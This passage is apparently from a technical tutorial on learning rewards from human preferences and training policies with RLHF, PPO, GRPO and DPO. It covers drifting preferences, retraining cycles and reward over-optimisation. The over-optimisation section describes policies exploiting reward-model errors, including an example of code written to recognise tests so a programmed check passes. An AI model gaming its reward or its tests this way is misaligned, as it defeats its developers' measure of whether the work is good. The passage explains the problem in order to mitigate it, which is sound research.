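This is almost the same assumption that dynamic IRL makes about a thirsty mouse. Hüyük and colleagues call the moving weights beliefs, and Ashwood and colleagues treat them as changes in what the animal wants, but the choices alone fit both readings equally well. If age comes to count for less, doctors may have learned that older patients do better than expected, or they may have decided that age is an unfair reason to turn someone down. A policymaker checking whether a new guideline changed practice can use the weights without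 knowing which of these happened, but someone building a system to serve the doctors' goals needs to know.

### The same kidney patients, days apart

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much moral preferences change over a few days. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including life years gained, years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

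On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent on difficult comparisons, where each patient was better in several respects. Keswani and colleagues take this link between difficulty and inconsistency as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same link for a person whose reward function never changes, because answers are more mixed when the two options have similar rewards. Under this model, rates of 6% and 20% correspond to fixed reward gaps of about 2.8 and 1.4.

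The measure of model stability provides better evidence of change. For every participant and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model to the 60 answers and used it to predict 10,000 random comparisons. They then scored the agreement between two sessions' models as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that agree on 85% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%, score 0.7. Noisy answers lower this score, but noise alone would lower it as much for sessions a day apart as for sessions a week apart. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), and growing boredom with the survey could have contributed to it.

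The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures. They trained neural networks on each person's answers and tested the networks on held-out answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. With a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but this model was less accurate for all groups.

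Some of that difference is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of a fixed preference can't predict careless answers. A second test, in which Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, is more informative about change. In three of four cases, the network's error for the unstable group grew with the number of questions since training.

### Asking again

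Asking the same question twice in one session and again later can separate noise from lasting change. Suppose the app asks the commuter twice in one day which road is better, and twice more a few months later. The table shows how often two answers would differ.

| What happened in between | Same day, at first | Same day, later | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (80% throughout) | 32% | 32% | 32% |
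| Preference reversed (80% to 20%) | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Share fell from 80% to 60% | 32% | 48% | 44% |

Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeat, but their response stability score combines them. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers. If they do, the same-day figures would be too low.

The last row could again result from either a higher b or a higher σ. An easy question can distinguish them, such as which road the commuter would pick if the toll were waived. An attentive commuter with b = 0.65 would pick the toll road 95% of the time, while a careless one with b = 0.40 and σ = 3.4 would pick it 71% of the time. The kidney study used easy questions as attention checks, offering a choice between a patient who would benefit and one who would gain no life years and was certain to reject the organ.

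To separate learning from a changed preference, the app can include the facts in the question, such as that the toll road takes 20 minutes and costs $4 and the free road takes 35 minutes. The commuter who was wrong about the free road should then give the same answers before and after learning its true travel time, while the other commuter's answers should change after the pay cut.

Asking people for their reasons could also help, but their accounts may be inaccurate. Participants who finished all five kidney sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people who answered most consistently gave ratings that differed most from their fitted models. They relied on only a few features but reported that more had mattered.

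Another approach is to wait until people know how a choice turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when they receive an email on a related topic. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32.

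One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy the chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another spent more time with the research literature and raised their ratings. Both are cases of learning, and a reward model trained only on the first ratings would not reflect what the participants learned.

The evidence is still thin. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. The repeated surveys may also have affected the second ratings, since one participant reported becoming more critical of flattering answers because of them.

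### Which preference should count

A change that corrects a mistake about the facts is easy to handle, because few people would want a system to keep following their opinion of a policy that no longer exists. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should likewise follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but the two can look identical. Over the sessions, the most stable participants in their study relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired and saving effort, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones.

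The usual technical remedies require someone to decide beforehand whether a person's answers changed because they reconsidered or because they were careless. Giving recent answers more weight suits a person who has reconsidered, but if they were only tired, the model is fitted to their mistakes. Careless answers call for a training method that tolerates wrong labels, which would treat a real change of mind as an error.

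Sometimes a preference has clearly changed, and the designer must still decide which version to follow. Suppose a participant thinks carefully on Monday and favours patients with children, then thinks just as carefully on Friday and favours those who have waited longest. Neither answer is an error. Following Friday's answers gives the later judgement priority over the earlier one, while averaging the two may produce a rule that the person held on neither day. The decision is harder if the system helped to change the person's mind. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people their inconsistent answers and asking them about their goals. This gives the person a say, but their reply is also a judgement made on a particular day.

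## Training a policy on the learned reward

The learned reward function scores behaviour, whichever version of a person's preferences the designer follows. A reinforcement learning algorithm must then find a policy that scores well. When the reward comes from human comparisons, researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### One training cycle

Suppose a navigation app recommends one of the commuter's two roads each morning, and the commuter follows the advice. The app's learned reward has a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, so the toll road scores −6 and the free road −7. At first the app recommends each road half the time. Training repeats four steps:

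1. The policy acts, here by recommending a road.
2. The learned reward scores the result.
3. The algorithm computes the advantage A, which is the score minus the score it expected in that state. The app expects −6.5 on average, so the advantage is 0.5 for the toll road and −0.5 for the free road.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

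The last step is a policy-gradient update:

change in the policy's parameters = α × A × ∇ log π(u | s)

The gradient, ∇ log π(u | s), is the direction that raises the probability of action u fastest. The app has one parameter, the log odds g of recommending the toll road. If p is the probability of that recommendation, the gradient is 1 − p for the toll road and −p for the free road. With p = 0.5, g changes by 0.5 × 0.5α after a morning on the toll road and by (−0.5) × (−0.5)α after a morning on the free road. Both changes equal 0.25α, so with α = 1 the app recommends the toll road 56% of the time after one morning on either road.

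Without subtracting the expected score, every score in this example would be negative, so taking the toll road one morning would make the policy less likely to choose it again. These errors would cancel out over many mornings, but learning would be slower.

For a robot, the learned reward usually scores each step, and the advantage of a step includes the discounted rewards that come later. For a language model, the state is the prompt, and the reward model gives one score to the finished answer. Many programs treat the whole answer as a single action, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF.

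### PPO and GRPO

The advantages describe the policy that produced the data, so they become unreliable once the policy has moved far from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes several updates from each batch of data but removes the incentive for large changes. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and a 50% chance of recommending the toll road, the objective stops rising once that chance reaches 60%. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an update mistakenly lowers the chance to 35%, then ρ is 0.7 and the objective is 0.7A, not 0.8A, so the next update still has a reason to reverse the mistake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic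 bound on the unclipped objective.

PPO gets its expected scores from a value network, which for language models is another large model that has to be trained alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

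Scores of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore updates the policy as strongly for a difference of 0.2 as for a difference of 4, even if the smaller difference is noise in the reward model.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

RLHF developers usually start from a model that already writes reasonable answers, and they keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, π_ref. They then maximise the learned reward minus a penalty:

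average of R(s, u) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(u | s) log[π(u | s)/π_ref(u | s)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

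This objective has an exact solution, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π\*(u | s) = π_ref(u | s) exp(R(s, u)/β) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange:

R(s, u) = β log[π\*(u | s)/π_ref(u | s)] + β log Z(s)

Substituting this expression for R turns the objective into β log Z(s) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π is π\*.

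If the reference policy recommends both roads equally often, the solution is the softmax rule with σ = β. This is the formula that described the commuter's inconsistency, but its parameter now reflects how cautiously the designer wants the app to behave. With β = 1, the app recommends the toll road on 73% of mornings. The penalty then takes 0.38 off the toll road's score and adds 0.62 to the free road's. Training stops at this point because both scores are −6.38 and neither road has an advantage.

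This policy is easy to compute directly for two roads, but for a language model Z(s) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute. Developers instead use PPO or GRPO to approximate the policy by trial and error.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged formula to avoid the trial and error. It expresses any reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. In a comparison, both answers have the same prompt, so the term β log Z(s) cancels and the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore fits the policy itself to the comparisons, by minimising

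loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

m = β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

If commuters prefer the toll road in 73% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at m = 1. If the reference policy gives both options equal probability, the trained policy then chooses the toll road with log odds of 1/β. Fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-penalised problem would give the same result.

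DPO did as well as PPO or better in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is also much simpler, because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

Basic DPO is simpler, but it learns only from the pairs in its dataset, while a reward model can score new answers that the policy produces as it improves, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO policies generalise compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. DPO also leaves a developer with no separate reward to inspect or replace. The policy contains an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), but changing it means retraining the policy.

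DPO's loss also depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, so training can reduce both probabilities. Suppose the app's reference policy recommends the toll road 40% of the time, the free road 40% and a third road 20%. Everyone who compares the first two prefers the toll road. A policy that recommends the three roads 20%, 2% and 78% of the time has a lower loss than the reference policy, even though it mostly recommends a road that nobody has evaluated.

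*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a model that rewrites search queries for a short-video service. With DPO alone, the probability of the preferred rewrites collapsed along with that of the rejected ones. The paper adds two terms to the loss. One holds the preferred rewrites above a fixed threshold and the rejected ones below it, and the other directly raises the probability of the preferred rewrites. The average reward was 1.93 with the added terms and 1.89 without them, so the collapse did not ruin DPO's results in that comparison. The more important benefit of the added terms may have been stability over months of retraining.

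*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of chat characters for Meta. The team began with an online form of DPO, which generates new answers during training, and switched to GRPO because it increased user engagement more. But they report that several other design choices can matter more than the loss.

### Training once or in rounds

The simplest plan is to fit the reward model once, freeze it and train a policy on it. The target stays still, and nobody has to collect more comparisons. But a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers has seen few good ones, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason why its scores become less reliable as the policy improves. (Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in Pong.)

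The alternative is to cycle through collecting data, updating the reward and updating the policy. Bai and his colleagues at Anthropic did this roughly once a week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and used that model to train a new policy.

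One experiment tested whether the improvement came from fresh data or only from having more data. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. Another learned from a set of the same size, split equally among comparisons of early answers, answers selected by an early reward model, and answers from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The weekly data were harder to learn from, because better answers are harder to tell apart. The final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons of early answers and 67% on those from the weekly policies.

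*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a tighter version of this loop. Every few hundred training steps, an expert model grades answers from the latest policy, and the developers fine-tune a cheaper reward model on those grades. Training then continues from the current policy instead of starting over.

Alternating can correct two problems that call for different treatment of the old data. If the policy has moved on to better answers, the old comparisons are still right, and mixing them with new ones helps the reward model cover a wider range of answers. But if the raters' preferences have changed, the old comparisons are wrong, and the mixture gives the same kind of average as the static fit to the commuter's 200 mornings. Bai and colleagues' experiment addresses only the first problem.

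### Rescoring stored experience

PPO and GRPO use each batch of experience for a few updates and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. They therefore need much less new experience, but the stored rewards become wrong when the reward function changes.

Suppose the buffer holds 900 toll-road trips with a score of −6 each, and b then doubles from 0.5 to 1. New toll-road trips score −8. After 100 of them, the buffer's average is −6.2, so the toll road still looks better than the free road at −7. The average would reach −7 only after 900 new trips.

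The app can correct this without new trips if it stored the minutes and dollars as well as the score. Each old trip took 20 minutes and cost $4, so its new score is −(0.2 × 20) − (1 × 4) = −8.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) did this for robots learning from comparisons. The system first explores with a built-in reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited, so that the first clips it shows people are varied. It then repeatedly asks for comparisons, updates the reward network, rescores the entire buffer and trains the policy. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy methods, which cope better with a changing reward because they learn only from recent behaviour, but need far more behaviour to learn from.

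Rescoring clearly improved learning when a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk. With 1,400 comparisons, the robot walked as well as one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. An on-policy version could not match the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. In these tests, a program answered the comparisons using a fixed true reward, so the learned reward changed only because the estimate was improving. Rescoring works the same way when a person's preferences change, provided that the newly learned reward matches them.

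Wen and colleagues took advantage of this when they replaced the text-only model that supplied their reward with one that also used other media. They kept their training procedure and only had to regenerate the scores.

Rescoring can't make stored trips useful if they are no longer possible, as would happen to the 20-minute trips if roadworks lengthened the toll road. Stored comparisons may also be out of date, and a computer can't update them the way it rescores trips, because only the commuter can say whether an old answer still holds.

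The policy's old value estimates also remain wrong after rescoring. In the bakery problem, the left turn has a Q-value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 because it leads to a street worth 2. Suppose the commuter stops liking the bakery, and the street's reward falls to 0. A Q-learning algorithm with α = 0.5 replays a rescored trip in order. On the first replay, the left turn's value stays at 1.8 because its update uses the street's old value, and then the street's value falls to 1. The turn's value falls to 1.35 on the second replay and 0.9 on the third. On longer trips, the correction takes more replays to reach the earliest actions.

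PPO's value network causes a similar problem. If the app recommends the toll road on 73% of mornings, the network learns to predict an average score of −6.27. After b doubles, the toll road's advantage is −8 + 6.27 = −1.73 and the free road's is −0.73. A free-road morning therefore makes the free road less likely, although it is now the better choice. On average, the policy still shifts toward the free road because the toll road's advantage is more negative, but individual updates are noisier until the network learns the new average. GRPO avoids this because it calculates its average from the current scores.

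Theory offers little guidance on how fast a reward can safely change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies a retrained reward model as a replacement for the task's reward, not an addition to it. The theorems that guarantee the best policy stays the same when designers add a shaping term therefore don't apply. Even for shaping terms, the review finds limited theory on how changing them affects systems with replay buffers and learned values.

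### Trying the road the policy disfavours

Rescoring can only use actions that the policy has tried. Suppose the commuter finds a podcast that makes the longer drive enjoyable, raising the free road's reward from −7 to −5. The toll road still scores −6, so the app can't detect the change from mornings on the toll road and has to recommend the free road to find out.

How soon it does so depends on β. The table assumes an even reference policy and an original gap of 1 in favour of the toll road.

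| β | Toll-road share before the change | Average mornings between free-road recommendations | Updates needed to return to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 149 | about 90 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 22,027 | about 11,600 |

At β = 0.1, the app would recommend the free road to each commuter about once in 60 years. With 10,000 commuters, it would collect about 45 free-road trips out of a million over 100 mornings. Those trips might reveal a change that affected everybody, but they would be almost no help in tracking one person.

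The last column shows that slow discovery is only part of the problem. It assumes that the app already knows both new rewards and takes the average policy-gradient step with α = 1, including the penalty:

g ← g + p(1 − p)(gap − βg)

The gap is now −1. At β = 0.1, p(1 − p) starts at about 0.00005, so even an app with perfect information would barely change its policy at first. A policy that almost always makes the same choice is slow to change and also slow to collect evidence.

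A large β in each round doesn't necessarily keep the policy close to the original model. If developers use the latest policy as the next round's reference, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again. With the same reward throughout, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Using the original model as the reference in every round avoids this build-up. As a compromise, Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial model and later versions as the reference.

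The app could also reserve some mornings for exploration. While the toll road is better, recommending the free road on one morning in 20 loses an average of 0.05 points a morning, compared with 0.27 for the policy at β = 1. Exploration can lose even less with text, because people can compare two answers without acting on either. Bai and colleagues noticed that training made their policies' answers less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions at once. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) makes this part of its algorithm, which draws the two answers in each comparison from two different policies, one of which can explore.

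### Retraining from live use

By 2026, several companies had described systems that they retrain repeatedly on data from their users. The table compares three of them with Anthropic's 2022 system.

| System | New version | Starting point | Main source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | About weekly | Original model | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| Meta's chat characters | About monthly | Llama 3.1 | Annotators' comparisons |
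| TikTok's query rewriter | Weekly | Last released version | Search-ranking model and users' clicks |
| Cursor's coding assistant | Up to every five hours | Current version | Users' responses to its code |

Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions of Meta's characters between January 2024 and April 2025. For each version, they sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare possible replies, updated the reward models and trained a policy. They ran a week-long randomised test of each of the eight versions released after the public launch, and seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The exception, version 12, had over-optimised its reward model, meaning its score kept rising after users had stopped benefiting.

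Wen and colleagues' rewriter takes a search query and the last video a user watched, and produces a more specific query. They retrained it repeatedly, each time on a new week of searches, and tested each version on the following week's searches. A new version replaced the old one only if it improved on three measures related to the reward and stayed within limits on four others, such as the length of its rewrites. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed.

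In early March, engineers upgraded the ranking model that supplies the reward. The main reward measure jumped in that week's comparison between the new and old rewriters, and another measure dropped sharply. Both returned to their usual range afterwards. This suggests that a weekly cycle can adapt to a sudden change in the reward, though it is a single case, and the engineers knew exactly when the change happened.

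It is less clear that the weekly updates were following changes in what users wanted, because each new version also had more training than the last, and extra training was already improving the rewriter before the weekly cycle began. Training a version for the same extra amount on old data would have shown how much the fresh data contributed.

Cursor's cycle is the fastest of these. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people using the current model, turning those users' responses into rewards, updating the model and testing it before release. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being updated. In randomised tests, users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

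Such a short cycle is possible because users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as the assistant takes on longer tasks, but also more informative, since users will be judging finished work. Some judgements take longer. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' chatbot study, the second ratings came an average of 44 hours after the first and were often lower. A system that retrained every five hours would have learned from the first ratings about eight times by then.

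## How optimising an approximate reward goes wrong

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still produce a bad policy. The comparisons cover answers from an earlier policy, and training moves the policy away from those answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores too highly. The usual result is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising.

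### A farm track that scores too well

Suppose the commuter could also drive to work on a farm track. The toll road is worth −6, the free road −7 and the track −10. The app's learned reward is correct for the two roads, but it gives the track −4 because the map lists the wrong speed limit. The reference policy recommends each of the two roads on 49.95% of mornings and the track on 0.1%. The average error of the learned reward over these recommendations is only 0.006 points.

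The table gives the best policy under the learned reward for several weights β of the KL penalty.

| β | KL divergence | Track's share | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.1% | −6.50 | −6.50 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.3% | −6.37 | −6.39 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.1% | −6.24 | −6.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 8.8% | −5.93 | −6.46 |
| 1/3 | 2.60 | 43% | −5.16 | −7.77 |
| 1/4 | 5.57 | 85% | −4.29 | −9.42 |

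Light optimisation helps because the app mostly learns to prefer the toll road, but stronger optimisation leads it to the track. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three answers, where the learned reward is a useful guide to the two common answers but badly wrong about the rare one.

Optimisation selects for errors even when the learned reward is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose an app chooses among 100 routes whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds random errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring route will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better, because about half of its lead comes from error. The result is worse than predicted, but the true reward still rises. For the true reward to fall, the errors usually have to grow as the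 policy enters unfamiliar situations, as they do on the farm track.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true reward to compare with, and collecting enough human ratings for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

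They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(G − L × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(G − L × log d)

The constants G and L depend on the reward model. G measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and L measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at d = G/(2L) for best-of-n and at d = exp(G/L − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

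Larger reward models had a smaller L, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell. In reinforcement learning, G hardly changed with reward model size. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

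Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If a policy can move a KL divergence of K and has M comparisons to learn from, its gain is at most

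σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. The best of N random draws improves only as √(2 log N), which is why the gain grows so slowly. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

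Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well. If the √(log M) pattern continued, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would add less than a tenth of what the 500-fold increase added. They used best-of-n and a reweighted sample of answers, and have not yet tested the pattern on policies trained by reinforcement learning or with human labels.

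Label quality matters too. In an experiment in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random, and quality, as measured by the stand-in for human judgement, declined late in training. The resulting policy had a win rate of 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for a policy trained with clean labels.

### Low training error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low average error in a reward model guarantees low regret for the resulting policy. They also proved that, for any fixed error, regret can still be high under some realistic data distributions.

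A one-step problem shows why both are true. Let ε be the learned reward's average error on the data, and let q be the probability of the rarest action in the data. The error on any single action can't exceed ε/q, because a larger error would push the average above ε by itself. The policy that is best under the learned reward therefore has a regret of at most 2ε/q. In the farm track example, q is 0.001, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require an average error below 0.0005. The actual error is 0.006, and always taking the track has a regret of 4. For a language model, the rarest answers have probabilities so small that no achievable error would give a useful guarantee.

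The guarantee therefore holds only if the data cover every action and the error is small compared with the rarest action's share of the data. It fails when a bad policy can take only actions that rarely appear in the data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed that similar problems persist with a KL penalty. Suppose all the common actions have a true reward of 0, and the reference policy takes one bad action, with a true reward of −10, one time in a million. At β = 1, the penalised policy takes the bad action half the time if its learned reward is 13.8. This error of 23.8 adds only 0.000024 to the average error on the reference policy's data. A larger β would require a larger error, but the average error could still be small if the bad action were rarer, because its weight in the average falls much faster than the required learned reward rises.

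*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward lost by optimising a learned reward instead of the true one can grow exponentially with the size of the learned reward's error and with 1/β. It also shows how to forecast the gain before training by sampling answers from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(R/β), as training would. This forecast can miss rare errors. A sample of 500 recommendations from the app has a 61% chance of never including the farm track, and the forecast would then show the true reward rising steadily as β fell.

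A reward model's benchmark accuracy is an equally rough guide to the quality of the policy it produces. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies when the reward model and policy were well matched.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, which limits how far optimisation can exploit errors in the approximate reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping in their experiments. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

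How well a penalty can work also depends on how common large errors are. Shifting a small share x of the policy's probability to an answer with reference probability p adds about x × log(x/p) to the KL divergence. If errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, scores rise more slowly than the divergence as the policy shifts to rarer answers. If they are heavy-tailed, some rare answers score so high that a tiny x is enough to raise the average score a lot. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the result is a reason for caution about other sources of reward.

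*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a penalty limits the damage without correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training succeeded with no KL penalty. One of its examples used rule-based rewards, which are programmed checks of, for example, whether a final answer in mathematics is correct. That success is weak evidence about learned rewards. A policy can exploit a programmed check too, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests, but an engineer can find the loophole and rewrite the check. A reward model's errors are harder to find and fix because they are spread through its weights.

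### Ensembles and pessimism

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree on familiar answers and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, but when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement.

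With an ensemble of reward models, this disagreement can serve as a warning. Suppose five models give the farm track scores of 4, −7, −8, −9 and −9, and all give the toll road −6. The track's average is −5.8, so an app that compares average scores still prefers it. If the app compares lowest scores instead, it prefers the toll road, because the track's lowest score is −9. The app could also subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, which lowers the track's score to about −18 if the multiple is one half.

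In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three options with five-model ensembles and a gold model, after flipping a quarter of the labels. With best-of-n, the plain average showed over-optimisation but the two pessimistic options did not. With PPO, the pessimistic options also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to DPO by taking the lowest of several policies' implicit rewards.

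Developers have to make scores from different reward models comparable before combining them. Comparison data determines the rewards for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant, and if that constant differs between models, taking the lowest score is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

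The main weakness is that the models can share the same errors. If all five models had learned from the same faulty map, all five would score the track at −4, and pessimism would change nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues found this in practice. Even with ensembles, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, but it takes much more compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble recovers the performance of the true reward, but they assume that the models' errors average out to zero.

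### Fresh labels on the current policy

Labelling the farm track would correct the error directly, and the policy shows where labels are needed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model in rounds. If n rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and G and L stay the same, the gain in true reward is L × d × log n larger than with one round. The second round adds 0.69Ld, and the fourth adds only 0.29Ld.

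Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a gold model providing the labels. The gap between learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round, and the gains levelled off after about three. After the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences.

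The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had already over-optimised, partly because their answers had become too uniform to provide useful alternatives. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger ones.

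*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Its proposed remedy uses the policy's internal activity to adapt the reward model as the policy changes. This may help detect unusual answers, but only people can say whether they like those answers, and collecting their labels takes time and money.

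### Stopping early

Early stopping uses the policy from the peak in the table instead of the one from the last row. The learned reward keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another measurement to find it.

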